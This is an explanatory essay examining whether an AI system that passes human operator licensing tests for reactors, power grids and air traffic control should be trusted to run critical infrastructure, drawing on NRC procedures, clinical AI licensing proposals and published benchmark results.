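# Is passing a human operator's test enough to let an automated system run critical infrastructure?

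## What must a human operator pass before running critical infrastructure?

Reactor operators, grid operators and air traffic controllers must all pass tests before they may work. Researchers have begun to use these tests to evaluate machines, so the question of whether a pass shows that an automated system can safely do the work alone is less hypothetical than it was. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, scored an AI model on fourteen past papers from the US reactor operator's examination and held it to the human pass mark. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, ran two control programs through exercises from the course that trains British controllers. A machine that passes the operator's test will lead people to ask why it still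 needs the operator, but neither team proposes to hand over the controls. Hwang and colleagues have in mind a "co-pilot" for a licensed human, and Carvell and colleagues want better teamwork between controllers and machines.

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers many people or halts essential services, such as power plants, grids, water supply and air traffic control. The operator is the person or machine that makes and carries out the real-time control decisions. Under autonomous control, an automated system decides and acts without a person approving each action. In assistive use, it informs or advises and a qualified person decides. The sufficiency claim is that passing the human operator's test is, on its own, enough evidence that a system is safe for autonomous control. Someone who rejects this claim can still think a pass is good evidence, but would want more.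 How much more depends partly on what the tests contain and how large a part they play in licensing a human operator.

### The reactor operator's licence

The reactor operator is the easiest case to follow from start to finish because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its licensing procedure in unusual detail, including the grading sheets. The current edition of the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* dates from September 2021 and covers two main grades of licence. A reactor operator works the controls, while a senior reactor operator directs that work and has to know more of the plant's rules. Nobody can apply for either licence alone; the utility that runs the plant must certify that it needs the person and ask the NRC for the examination. The candidate must then pass every part, so a high written score cannot make up for failing the simulator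 test.

The first requirement is medical. A physician examines the applicant, the utility certifies the result, and the NRC decides whether to license the person outright, with conditions, or not at all. The examination has no score. Its purpose is to exclude anyone whose medical condition could cause an operating error that endangers the public, and operators repeat it every two years.

The utility trains its operators, normally under a programme accredited by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. The accredited programme has its own education and experience requirements, which the NRC cannot waive. A new operator must also have made at least five significant control manipulations on the plant or on a simulator that matches it. A manipulation is significant if it changes the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away) enough for the operator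 to see clear effects on the plant. Supervising a colleague's manipulation does not count. At least about two weeks before the plant-specific examination, a senior manager at the site signs a statement that the applicant has met all the requirements.

Until March 2022, the NRC's series of examinations began with a separate one, the Generic Fundamentals Examination (GFE). Its 50 multiple-choice questions covered the physics and engineering common to all plants with the same broad type of reactor. The NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations for Reactor Operators* lists 22 questions on components, 14 on reactor theory and 14 on thermodynamics. An NRC cover sheet from one of the papers allows three hours. Candidates needed 80%, and only those who reached it could go on to the examination for their own plant, according to the NRC's *General Information* page on the GFE.

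About 13,000 people took the GFE between 1989 and 2021. They averaged about 91%, and about 96% of them passed. These results depended heavily on the mix of questions. Of the 50 questions on each exam, 40 came unchanged from a question bank that the NRC publishes, five were bank questions with significant changes, and five were new. Candidates got 94 to 95% of the unchanged questions right, in the mid-to-high 80s on the altered ones, and only in the low-to-mid 70s on the new ones, which is below the pass mark. New questions may have been harder for other reasons, such as untested wording. Still, the NRC found the same pattern consistently from 2001, when it began keeping the data, and the most likely explanation is that candidates studied the bank. A GFE score therefore measured a mixture of understanding and familiarity with the questions, even for human candidates.

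The paper also deliberately left out site-specific regulations, emergency procedures and technical specifications, which are the binding limits within which a plant must operate. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this and confine their claims to the generic knowledge part of a licence.

The NRC ended the GFE for reasons that had little to do with what it tested. *Generic Fundamentals Examination Update* (Buchanan, 2019), a set of NRC slides, explains that the agency had cut the sittings from four a year to two to save on contracts, and requests for site-specific examinations then bunched into peaks that its staff could not support. The regulations had also envisaged a single written examination all along. For examinations from 17 March 2022 onwards, the NRC has had fundamentals questions included in the site-specific paper, and a later NRC review looked at how well that worked in 2022 and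 2023. The old GFE papers are still public, which makes them convenient for testing machines, but a machine's GFE score compares it with candidates for an examination that is no longer given separately.

The site-specific written examination now serves the purpose of both. The utility may write and grade it, but the NRC supplies the outline and must approve the exam before it is given. The pass mark is 80%, and NRC standards don't allow rounding up, so 79.9% is a fail. Reactor operator candidates get six hours. Candidates for the senior licence answer 25 more questions and must score at least 70% on those and 80% overall.

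One senior question draws on a plant's technical specifications, which require staff to stop moving spent fuel immediately if the water in the storage pool is outside its limits. Someone who knows only that rule would leave a fuel assembly hanging from the crane. According to the document that explains the basis for the rule, staff may still move the assembly to a safe position, so the correct answer is to finish the move and then stop. Where they can, question writers base the wrong answers on misconceptions that are common among candidates, because the exam has to separate competent people from less competent ones. To keep the questions secure, utility staff with detailed knowledge of an exam may not teach or coach the people about to take it.

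The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), which guides staff who review new reactor designs, separates knowledge, which oral, written or computer-based tests can usually assess, from the skills and abilities that an examiner can assess only by watching someone work. The operating test covers those skills and abilities. The utility may draft this test too, but NRC examiners administer it.

The test has two parts. In one, the walkthrough, a candidate for a first licence carries out 15 tasks, such as starting an emergency diesel generator and connecting it to the grid. Most take place in the control room or simulator. The rest take place in the plant, where the candidate describes each action (which way the valve wheel turns, what the valve stem should do) without touching the equipment. In some tasks the expected method fails partway through, and the candidate has to find the alternative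 in the procedures. A few have strict time limits. Candidates may consult the references they would have on shift, but they must know certain settings and immediate emergency actions from memory.

In the other portion, up to three candidates work as a crew on a simulator through two or three scenarios, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The scenarios sample what the job might involve, and their writers use the plant's own risk assessment to find the accident sequences that contribute most to the chance of core damage. Examiners grade a reactor operator on four competencies: diagnosing what is happening, using procedures and technical specifications, working the controls, and communicating. They grade each out of 3 and take off more points for more serious errors.

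To pass, a candidate normally needs more than 1.8 in every competency and no more than one critical error, the most serious kind. The NRC accepts a lower grade for communication if all the others reach 2.0. A candidate can pass despite one critical error because a competency usually consists of three factors with nearly equal weights, so losing all credit for one still leaves a grade of about 2 if the other two are free of errors. An examiner who thinks an error had serious safety consequences may recommend failure regardless of the grades. An examiner may also recommend a pass for someone whose several minor errors add up to a fail. In either case, the examiner must justify the decision in writing and get agreement from the NRC office that runs the licensing programme.

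Once licensed, operators must also pass periodic requalification examinations. When the NRC itself conducts one at an existing plant, it is a shorter version of the licensing examination, with a three-hour written examination, five walkthrough tasks and usually two simulator scenarios. Examiners assess the crew as well as each member of it. For plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for commercial reactors, eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* allows no more than 24 months between examinations. An operator who fails cannot perform licensed duties until he or she has completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. Utilities must also ensure that their operators do the job often enough to stay proficient.

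The NRC can waive any or all of the tests for an experienced operator who moves to a comparable plant. In past cases it has accepted 520 hours of work as a licensed operator in the previous two years as "extensive" experience. It also wants evidence that the person did that work competently and safely and has learned the new plant's procedures. The NRC therefore already treats a record of safe operation as a possible substitute for an examination, and a machine that has only passed the examination does not have that record.

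### Grid operators and air traffic controllers

Grid operators in North America need a certificate from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the continent's bulk power system. NERC offers four examinations for different control room roles: reliability; balancing, interchange and transmission; transmission alone; and balancing alone (balancing means keeping generation matched to demand). Subject experts use a survey of working operators about their jobs to write an outline that ties each question to a task. Certified operators then develop the questions with help from test design specialists. The examinations test job skills and knowledge of the reliability standards, for both normal running and emergencies. Operators keep the certificate by completing approved continuing education every three years and, unlike reactor operators, don't have to take a repeat examination. NERC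 also lists no separate practical test, so for grid operation, the claim that passing the human test is enough would rest on a written examination alone.

At the other extreme, instructors judge trainee air traffic controllers mostly by watching them work. Carvell and colleagues describe the first stage of training at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. It is a five-month basic course with classroom teaching and about 30 simulator exercises, in which trainees direct traffic in fictional airspace by giving spoken instructions to someone playing the pilots. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. For safety, trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. They also learn to give instructions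 that should keep the aircraft apart even if the controller issues no more. The requirements come from UK law and the Civil Aviation Authority, and trainees also take written and oral examinations on subjects such as aviation law.

In the final assessment, as Carvell and colleagues reproduced it for their programs, a candidate must be judged satisfactory in every competency assessed, rather than reach a mark such as 80%. Instructors write a report on each run and grade each competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and looks into anything short of full marks. A small isolated slip will probably not matter, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

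A trainee who passes the basic course is still a long way from working alone. The course is deliberately simpler than real operations. The trainee next trains for a particular kind of control, and then at the unit where they will work, handling live traffic alongside a qualified instructor who can take over. The controller may handle that unit's traffic without an instructor only after a further assessment there. A program that passed the basic course would have completed only the first of these stages.

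### What surrounds the operator

Licensed operators rely on colleagues and written procedures as well as their own knowledge and skill, and the reactor tests include both. Candidates take the simulator test as a crew and check one another's actions as they would on shift. Examiners hold a candidate responsible for a mistake even if a colleague catches it in time, and may also mark down candidates who notice a colleague's error and leave it uncorrected. An instructor plays everyone else the control room might call on, including maintenance supervisors, chemistry technicians and the auxiliary operators out in the plant. Written procedures cover normal running, alarms and emergencies, and much of the grading concerns whether the candidate found and followed the right one.

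Supervision continues after the examination. A senior operator directs the reactor operator's work, and an operator returning to licensed duty after an absence must first work at least 40 hours of shifts under another operator's direction. The licence also carries personal duties and penalties.

Automatic systems back up human operators. A reactor has protection that shuts it down, and safety equipment that starts by itself, when conditions pass set limits. Examiners rely on this protection when grading candidates. Under the NRC standards, a mistake that triggers an automatic shutdown is a significant error, one grade below critical, if a proper response would have avoided the shutdown. The candidate loses points, but a real reactor would have shut down safely. Similarly, grids have relays that disconnect a faulty line within moments, and airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment in case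 a controller errs.

Under the NRC's 2026 guidance for new reactors, each Part 53 plant can have its own operator examination, based on an analysis of what people at that plant have to do. NRC staff expect these examinations to be smaller than the present ones because they expect the new designs to rely less on operators for safety. Because each examination covers the work that the plant's design leaves to people, the same mark at two plants could represent quite different amounts of responsibility.

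## What is the case for accepting the same test from a machine?

A regulator that licenses a person relies partly on a test to predict how that person will behave at the controls. The case for treating a machine the same way has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Society already accepts the operator's test as proof of competence.
2. Competence is what makes an operator safe.
3. What matters is how an operator performs, not what produces the performance.
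4. This machine has passed the test on the same terms as a person.
5. Therefore, regulators should allow this machine to operate without a person approving its actions.

The argument is strongest if the machine has passed everything that a human candidate must pass, including the walkthrough, the simulator scenarios and the later requalification examinations, and has the same automatic protection behind it. It is easy to dismiss if the machine has passed only the GFE, a 50-question multiple-choice paper, because the NRC never licensed anyone on that alone. The machine also only has to be as safe as the person who would otherwise have the job, and that person isn't infallible. A candidate can pass the NRC's simulator test despite a critical error. Anyone who would license the person but not the machine therefore needs a reason other than the test's imperfection, because the test is imperfect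 for people too.

Researchers who test language models already rely on the idea that the test proves competence. Hwang and colleagues argue that a strong score on a professional licensing examination is meaningful evidence of expertise, because professionals administer these examinations and grade them against fixed criteria. But so far society has accepted a pass only from human beings. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the example of a pilot, who can tell from an odd sound or vibration that something is wrong with the aircraft, and who has a strong interest in not crashing it. Licensing may assume that a person has such abilities and motives without assessing them. One objection to the first premise is therefore that a pass may mean less when nobody can make that assumption. Another is that regulators ask human operators for much more than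 a pass.

The premise that competence makes an operator safe faces different objections. A system may be competent only in conditions that resemble its tests, and showing that its failures are rare may take more testing than is practical. People may also trust a human operator partly because the operator has to answer for mistakes, which has little to do with competence.

Saripalli (2018), in *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*, compares driving software to medicines to argue that only performance matters. The US Food and Drug Administration asks how well a drug works and how severe its side effects are, and a company can show both without knowing the mechanism. Saripalli, who develops autonomous shuttles, would judge driving software by its results too, since researchers can't always explain why a machine-learning system works. The analogy is weak in one respect, because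 a drug trial measures whether patients get better, while an operator's test measures something that examiners hope will predict safe operation. How a machine achieves its score matters if it goes wrong in different ways from a person with the same score, or if every copy of it goes wrong at once.

The remaining premise is that the machine has passed the test. Its scores can settle this question of fact, provided that it had not been exposed to the questions beforehand.

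### Requirement, evidence or proof

People who want machines to pass human tests may mean that a pass is necessary, that it is useful evidence, or that it is sufficient. A pass is necessary if a machine that fails should not operate. It is useful evidence if safe machines are more likely to pass than unsafe ones. It is sufficient if a regulator needs to know nothing else. A call for a compulsory test can easily sound like a claim that a pass is sufficient, when it implies only that a pass is necessary.

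Suppose half of all candidate machines are unsafe, and every safe machine passes the test, but so does one in five of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 machines, 60 pass, and 10 of those are unsafe. The test cuts the risk from one in two to one in six, so a pass is good evidence of safety, and it makes sense to bar every machine that fails. But no regulator would let a machine run a reactor with a one in six chance that it was unsafe. A pass can also be sufficient without being necessary, if a long record of safe operation can replace it, as it sometimes does for experienced reactor operators.

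Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave reasons to think a test is necessary for driverless cars. Manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in ability, as human drivers do. The cars of 2015 also handled rain and snow badly, and some drifted over the centre line on curves in good weather.

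Sivak and Schoettle would license a vehicle that passed a test, but their test would be broader than the one people take. It would add visual pattern recognition, such as spotting a fallen power line or a flooded road. No US state tested drivers for this, presumably because all people are good at it. They left open whether an examiner should pass a car that keeps to the speed limit while merging into much faster traffic, which is legal but might be dangerous.

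Sivak and Schoettle doubted that self-driving cars should get their licences in stages, as young American drivers do. A new driver starts in easy conditions because practice there helps with harder ones later. But daytime experience doesn't help a self-driving car at night if its sensors don't work in the dark. Sivak and Schoettle would therefore restrict a licence only if the manufacturer had chosen to limit its cars to certain conditions. An upgraded car would have to pass a further test to get a full licence.

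Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre for autonomous vehicles, wanted only a national test of basic skills, such as turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign and yielding to a small pedestrian (Krisher, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, 2024). The United States was relying on companies to certify their own vehicles. Liu thought a company ready for large-scale deployment should find the test "small cake", and he accepted that no test could prevent every crash. He was therefore proposing the test as a necessary condition. A test that every serious company passes easily will keep out bad vehicles, but it can't distinguish an excellent vehicle from a barely adequate one.

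Saripalli came closest to arguing that passing a human operator's test is enough, but he wanted a more rigorous test for self-driving cars than the one people take. He proposed putting human drivers and driving software through the same scenarios over many trials and certifying any car that did at least as well as the people. The scenarios would include construction zones, wrong-way vehicles, bad weather and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. He wanted the extra rigor because examiners can't count on a machine to have instincts or a sense of self-preservation.

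### Licensing clinical AI

In medicine, a bill in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) thought independent practice "may still be a stretch" but proposed licensing AI much as states license clinicians.

Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a stage-by-stage comparison of licensing for doctors and for medical AI. The AI would pass technical tests of set competencies instead of board examinations, and complete a supervised pilot at an accredited centre instead of residency, the period when new doctors practise under supervision. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would then decide which of those functions to allow. The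 developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a licensing board could put the system on probation, require a software patch or revoke the licence.

Alon Bergman told Penn LDI about a similar plan, based on a 2026 paper he wrote with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. An AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty examinations. This standard is much stricter than requiring a pass, since about half of those candidates would not meet it. The AI would then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for limited work, perhaps taking patients' histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

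Both plans require an examination for entry and leave the decision about autonomy for later. This follows from the comparison with doctors, who also need more than an examination to practise independently. Someone who wants regulators to treat a machine like a human candidate should expect it to go through the supervised period as well.

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, goes further. It would create a new kind of licensed healthcare provider, including systems that diagnose patients and prescribe most drugs without a person supervising each case. Every new applicant would start with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. A state official would then grant a full licence after finding that the system's performance "meets or exceeds human benchmarks" and that it has met the other agreed safety benchmarks. An applicant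 with clear evidence could ask for the full licence sooner.

The bill makes human-level performance almost enough for autonomy, but the system would demonstrate it by treating patients rather than by passing a doctor's examination. Much depends on what counts as a human benchmark, which the bill's definitions leave open. A system could also start work before anyone has judged it. If the official misses the deadline for a decision, an applicant who swears that it has met the minimum requirements automatically receives a provisional licence for up to 90 days. ALEC, an association of state legislators, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

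### Reactors, grids and airspace

A search of research papers on the reactor examination, air traffic control and the licensing of autonomous systems found no one who argues that passing a human operator's test is enough to let a machine run critical infrastructure. The search was small and did not cover grid operation or the news, so the claim may well have defenders, but the researchers who have given machines the operators' tests do not make it.

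Hwang and colleagues treat a pass as evidence that a model has knowledge relevant to operation. They warn that language models tend to produce fluent but false answers, and that a single wrong recommendation about a procedure could have severe consequences at a reactor. A candidate can pass the written examination with one in five answers wrong, so a model that passes could still make such an error. This is one reason to have a licensed person check what the model recommends.

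Carvell and colleagues use part of the controllers' assessment to measure their programs' progress. The programs send instructions through a software interface instead of speaking to pilots, and the team has left out communication and human factors for now. A program that passed would have satisfied the assessor in four of the six competencies that human trainees need. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes the simulator used in the trials, reports that the developers also used the instructors' judgements to guide further work on the programs. Using the assessment in these ways is sensible even if a pass wouldn't justify autonomous control.

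More general work on certification doesn't make the claim either. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) calls licensing an AI as an operator "a promising direction of study" but not a near-term solution, and says the standards for certifying software are a better fit. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* treats the human licence as a starting point. A certifier would list what the licence assesses, work out how to assess each item in a machine, and then do the same for the abilities the licensing process assumes people have.

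### What a machine candidate has in its favour

A machine's most obvious advantage as a candidate is that it can sit the test as often as examiners like. A person who would get 75% of all possible questions right falls short of the NRC's 80% pass mark, but still has about one chance in four of passing a 50-question paper if each question is an independent draw. With 5,000 questions, which a machine could easily answer but a human candidate could not, the chance is almost zero.

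In practice, the supply of new questions limits repeated testing. Hwang and colleagues found only 3,227 distinct questions in the NRC's two public banks, and a machine may have been trained on them. Simulator scenarios are easier to vary, so repeating simulator tests may be more useful.

Examiners who test one machine in depth also learn something about every identical copy, whereas each new human operator needs a separate examination. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* notes that testing every human operator in depth would be impractical, but also that the differences between people give some protection against all of them failing in the same way. A fleet of identical machines doesn't have that protection.

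Machines don't get tired, either. A human candidate can take the test rested and then work night shifts for years. Sivak and Schoettle point out that limited attention is not a problem for a self-driving car, even in its first mile. In this respect, a machine's test result should be a better guide to its later work than a person's. A software update could make the result out of date, but the machine can take the test again. Saripalli would put updates through the same comparison with human drivers.

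Finally, a shared test lets a regulator compare a machine directly with people, which a test designed only for machines would not. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade 19 runs of about half an hour each, some by human trainees and some by the researchers' programs. At least seven instructors graded each run independently. The researchers wanted to check how consistently instructors grade, but the same setup could show whether instructors rate a program's work above or below a trainee's.

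### The charge of a double standard

A stricter rule for machines does harm if it keeps a worse human operator in the job. Emanuel told Southwick, in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), that the public forgives a fatal mistake more readily when a person made it. If regulators share that attitude, they may reject a machine that would kill fewer people than human operators do.

Emanuel and several co-authors took the argument further in an August 2026 paper on autonomous medical AI. They claim that once an AI working alone outperforms a doctor working alone, adding the doctor makes the results worse. In Emanuel's example, an AI that is right 99.9% of the time makes ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who catches all ten but wrongly overrules 0.2% of the correct answers adds about 20 new mistakes, so the total rises from ten to about 20. The same arithmetic would apply to a controller supervising a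 very accurate machine, so keeping a person in charge may not always be the cautious choice.

Whether any AI is that good in practice is a separate question. Southwick reports Eric Topol's objection that the paper's evidence came from simulated cases, not real medicine, and the authors agree that few of the studies took place in real clinics. Two of them also have a financial interest. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs a virtual primary care company. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, who insists that "physicians have to be in the loop". Emanuel himself says that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a stricter rule for machines saves lives or leads to more deaths.

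The Cicero Institute argues that patients already suffer from doctor shortages and long waits, so a regulator who waits for more evidence is choosing to let that harm continue. Under its bill, a new rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and written findings of a risk to patients. This puts much of the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas a reactor operator must prove competence to the NRC.

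The argument from delay is strongest where the human alternative is poor or missing. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, where a patient may wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours. A reactor can't run without licensed operators, so the alternative to the machine there is a trained crew, and delay probably does much less harm.

Even where people perform badly, the charge of a double standard doesn't show that passing the test is enough for a machine. The charge is fair against a regulator who demands more safety from a machine than from a person for no reason. But if a pass leaves more doubt about a machine than about a person, a regulator who wants the same level of safety from both will need more evidence about the machine.

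## How do AI systems perform on operators' tests?

The case for treating a machine like a human candidate depends on the machine having passed the test, and results so far are mixed. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model a set of reactor fundamentals exams, and it passed just over half. Carvell and colleagues tested an air traffic control program that eventually satisfied its assessor in every graded area except safety. Other researchers have quizzed language models about the power grid and had one move the control rods of a simulated reactor, but operators don't take either of those tests.

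### Reactor fundamentals

Hwang and colleagues used every GFE paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, because March was the only sitting with papers available for every year. Seven papers were for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. The public copies mark three of the 700 questions as deleted, leaving 697. The researchers graded each paper separately by the NRC's rules, so the model needed 40 right answers to pass each one.

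Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, a model that Google has released for anyone to download. It has 31 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and can read diagrams as well as text. They chose it because a utility could run it on a single workstation with no internet connection. Utilities often can't send plant documents to an outside company, and regulators want to be able to inspect a system that advises operators. The researchers were therefore more interested in whether a model that a utility could host would pass than in whether the best model could.

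As supplied, Gemma answered 51.94% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing, and passed none of the 14 papers. Hwang and colleagues then tried to improve it through fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning means further training on examples from a particular field. They took the NRC's public question banks, removed every question whose wording matched one in the test papers, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, explain the correct answer to each remaining question step by step. They trained Gemma on 3,577 of these explanations. For retrieval, a search program looked through seven volumes of US Department of Energy training handbooks for passages relevant to each exam question and gave them to Gemma.

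| Version of Gemma | All questions | Papers passed | Text-only questions | Questions with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 51.9% | 0 of 14 | 47.2% | 71.3% |
| With handbook passages | 62.3% | 0 of 14 | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 of 14 | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with handbook passages | 79.8% | 8 of 14 | 82.5% | 68.4% |

Hwang and colleagues also tried dividing the handbooks into sections instead of passages of equal length, and including handbook passages in the fine-tuning. None of these versions passed more than five papers.

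The best version's score of 79.77% has a 95% confidence interval of 76.6% to 82.6%, so the model's underlying accuracy could be above or below the pass mark. The model passed eight of the 14 papers, about as many as a candidate with exactly an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass on average. Which eight that candidate passed would be largely luck. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the model passes the NRC examination, and they point out that nobody would call a person who passed eight sittings out of 14 reliably qualified. Real candidates passed about 96% of the time.

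That comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, though. Human candidates had probably studied most of the questions in advance, and they averaged only in the low-to-mid 70s on the new ones. Gemma's fine-tuning left out the exact questions on its test, so its 80% may be more comparable to the human score on new questions than to the overall human average of 91%. The gap in understanding is therefore probably smaller than the gap in pass rates, but this doesn't show that the model understands reactors better than the candidates did, because the new questions may have been harder.

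Some of the training questions were still close variants of test questions. To check whether this mattered, Hwang and colleagues dropped 93 test questions that resembled something in the training set. The best version's accuracy rose only from 79.77% to 79.80%, and it passed nine papers instead of eight. They couldn't remove anything that Google had used in Gemma's original training. If that training included the question banks, they helped the model little, since it started at 52%.

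### Weaknesses behind the score

About a fifth of the questions came with a figure, such as a piping diagram or a graph. The best version got 68.4% of these right, well below the pass mark, compared with 82.5% of the text-only questions. Before fine-tuning, Gemma had done much better on the questions with figures than on the others. Fine-tuning raised its text-only score by about 31 points, but its score on questions with figures fell by about six.

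Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of the model that handles language, not the part that processes images. That may be why the figure questions didn't benefit, but the images may not have been the problem. Questions with figures cover different material from the rest and are most common in the section on plant components. The six-point drop also amounts to only eight questions. Still, human operators have to read diagrams like these at work, and a candidate could pass an exam while doing badly on them.

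The 2015 boiling water paper exposed a different weakness in the fine-tuned model. The original model scored 48% on it, less than 4 points below its average for boiling water papers. The fine-tuned model scored 64% without the handbooks and 68% with them, in each case about 11 points below its own average. If the paper had simply been hard, the original model should have struggled too. Hwang and colleagues think the paper covered material that was scarce in the fine-tuning questions. They warn that a model would not become less confident when it met such a gap, and conclude that anyone who deploys a model should check what its training covered.

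This is plausible, but one exam is weak evidence for it. Hwang and colleagues say that the score on a 50-question exam is uncertain by plus or minus about 11 points, and they draw no conclusions from a pass or fail on a single exam. Among 14 exams, one result this low could easily be bad luck. The fine-tuned versions all did worse than usual on this exam, but they had trained on almost the same questions, so their results aren't independent confirmation. The practical advice holds either way, because an average over many exams can hide a topic that the model has barely learned.

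The multiple-choice format also limits what the study can show. A right answer earns the same mark whether the reasoning behind it is sound or faulty. Hwang and colleagues did not measure how often the model's explanations were false, or whether it could tell when it was likely to be wrong. An operator who is unsure can consult a procedure or ask a colleague, so a person who gets one question in five wrong is much safer if they know which answers are doubtful. Hwang and colleagues add that the examination does not test real-time judgement or awareness of a changing situation. They would use a model at this level to find reference material and cross-check an operator's reasoning.

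### Frontier models and the power grid

Hwang and colleagues wanted a model that a utility could host, so they did not test frontier models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their study is therefore a poor guide to the highest score that AI could get on the GFE. They note that GPT-4 passed all three steps of the US medical licensing examination without special medical training. They wouldn't assume the same for reactors, because much less has been published about operating reactors than about medicine or law. But a model that fits on a workstation can get to the borderline after studying a few thousand questions, so it would not be surprising if a frontier model passed comfortably.

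The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, has tested frontier models on a related subject with its power-sector benchmark and released the results in December 2025. The test set has more than 2,100 questions and answers, according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) reports that 94 experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover 35 areas of the industry.

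The benchmark has three phases. Models first answer multiple-choice questions without looking anything up, then answer multiple-choice questions with web search, and finally give short answers to open-ended questions with web search. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from the month before the release, gives nine models' scores in the first phase. The scores ranged from 76% for GPT OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 86% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

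The slides give results for four models in all three phases. EPRI ran each model three times and reported the median. It gave harder questions more weight, so a question for an expert counted three times as much as one for an early-career engineer.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
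| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Every model's score fell by between 21 and 36 points when it had to produce the answer itself. Losing the chance to guess explains only a little of the drop. If each multiple-choice question had four options and a model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have to know 84% of the answers to score 88%, so guessing would add only about 4 points. The options probably also helped by reminding a model of the right answer or letting it rule out wrong ones. Some of the drop may come from the marking, since a short answer can be right without matching the one the expert wrote. EPRI marked the answers automatically but could have an expert review difficult cases.

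Multiple choice also hid differences between the models. With web search, all four scored 88% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 15 points on open-ended ones. The GFE is entirely multiple-choice, whereas an operator facing an unexpected alarm has to work out the cause without a list of options. The options presumably raise human candidates' GFE scores too, but those candidates go on to a practical test.

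Published scores on the hardest open-ended questions differ. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 63% and the other four models, including Perplexity's Sonar Pro, scored between 46% and 59%. EPRI reports that the top models scored between 46% and 71% on expert-level questions. In both reports, the best model got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

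These scores are for 2025 models, and developers have since released better ones. In March 2026, EPRI's *Four Key Insights* (2026) still reported much the same figures: 83% to 86% for the leading models on multiple choice, and about 27 points lower on open-ended questions. It also reported that the best downloadable models scored about 81% on multiple choice, nearly matching the leading commercial models' scores from a year earlier. EPRI updates the results in *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as it tests new models. Because models are changing so fast, the 2025 results are more useful for showing how question format affects scores than for estimating how well the best models perform now.

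The benchmark also differs from an operator's test because its questions cover what engineers, planners and other utility staff should know, and it has no pass mark. A grid operator needs NERC's certificate, and EPRI's scores don't show whether any of these models would have earned it. EPRI Journal recommends starting with tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and do little damage, such as drafting and summarising, and requiring human oversight wherever safety or reliability is at stake. EPRI next plans to try AI assistants in the daily work of some member utilities. That should give better evidence of how useful they are on the job, though still only as assistants.

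### Machine Basic Training

The most developed practical test for machines is in air traffic control. Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Over a year, they held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to adapt the NATS basic course for software. They call the result Machine Basic Training.

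The programs train and take their assessments in BluebirdDT, a simulator of British airspace in which the team has recreated the exercises from the human course. Developers can run a program on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the assessment exercises stay hidden until the test, as they do for human trainees.

To check that BluebirdDT was realistic enough, the team replayed in it the instructions that real trainees had given in the college's own simulator, and compared the paths of the aircraft. The average differences were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and less than 40 feet vertically, both small compared with the required separation. In one of the three assessment exercises, about 8% of aircraft strayed further than the instructors thought acceptable, so the team checked those by hand to make sure the errors hadn't created or removed a potential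 collision.

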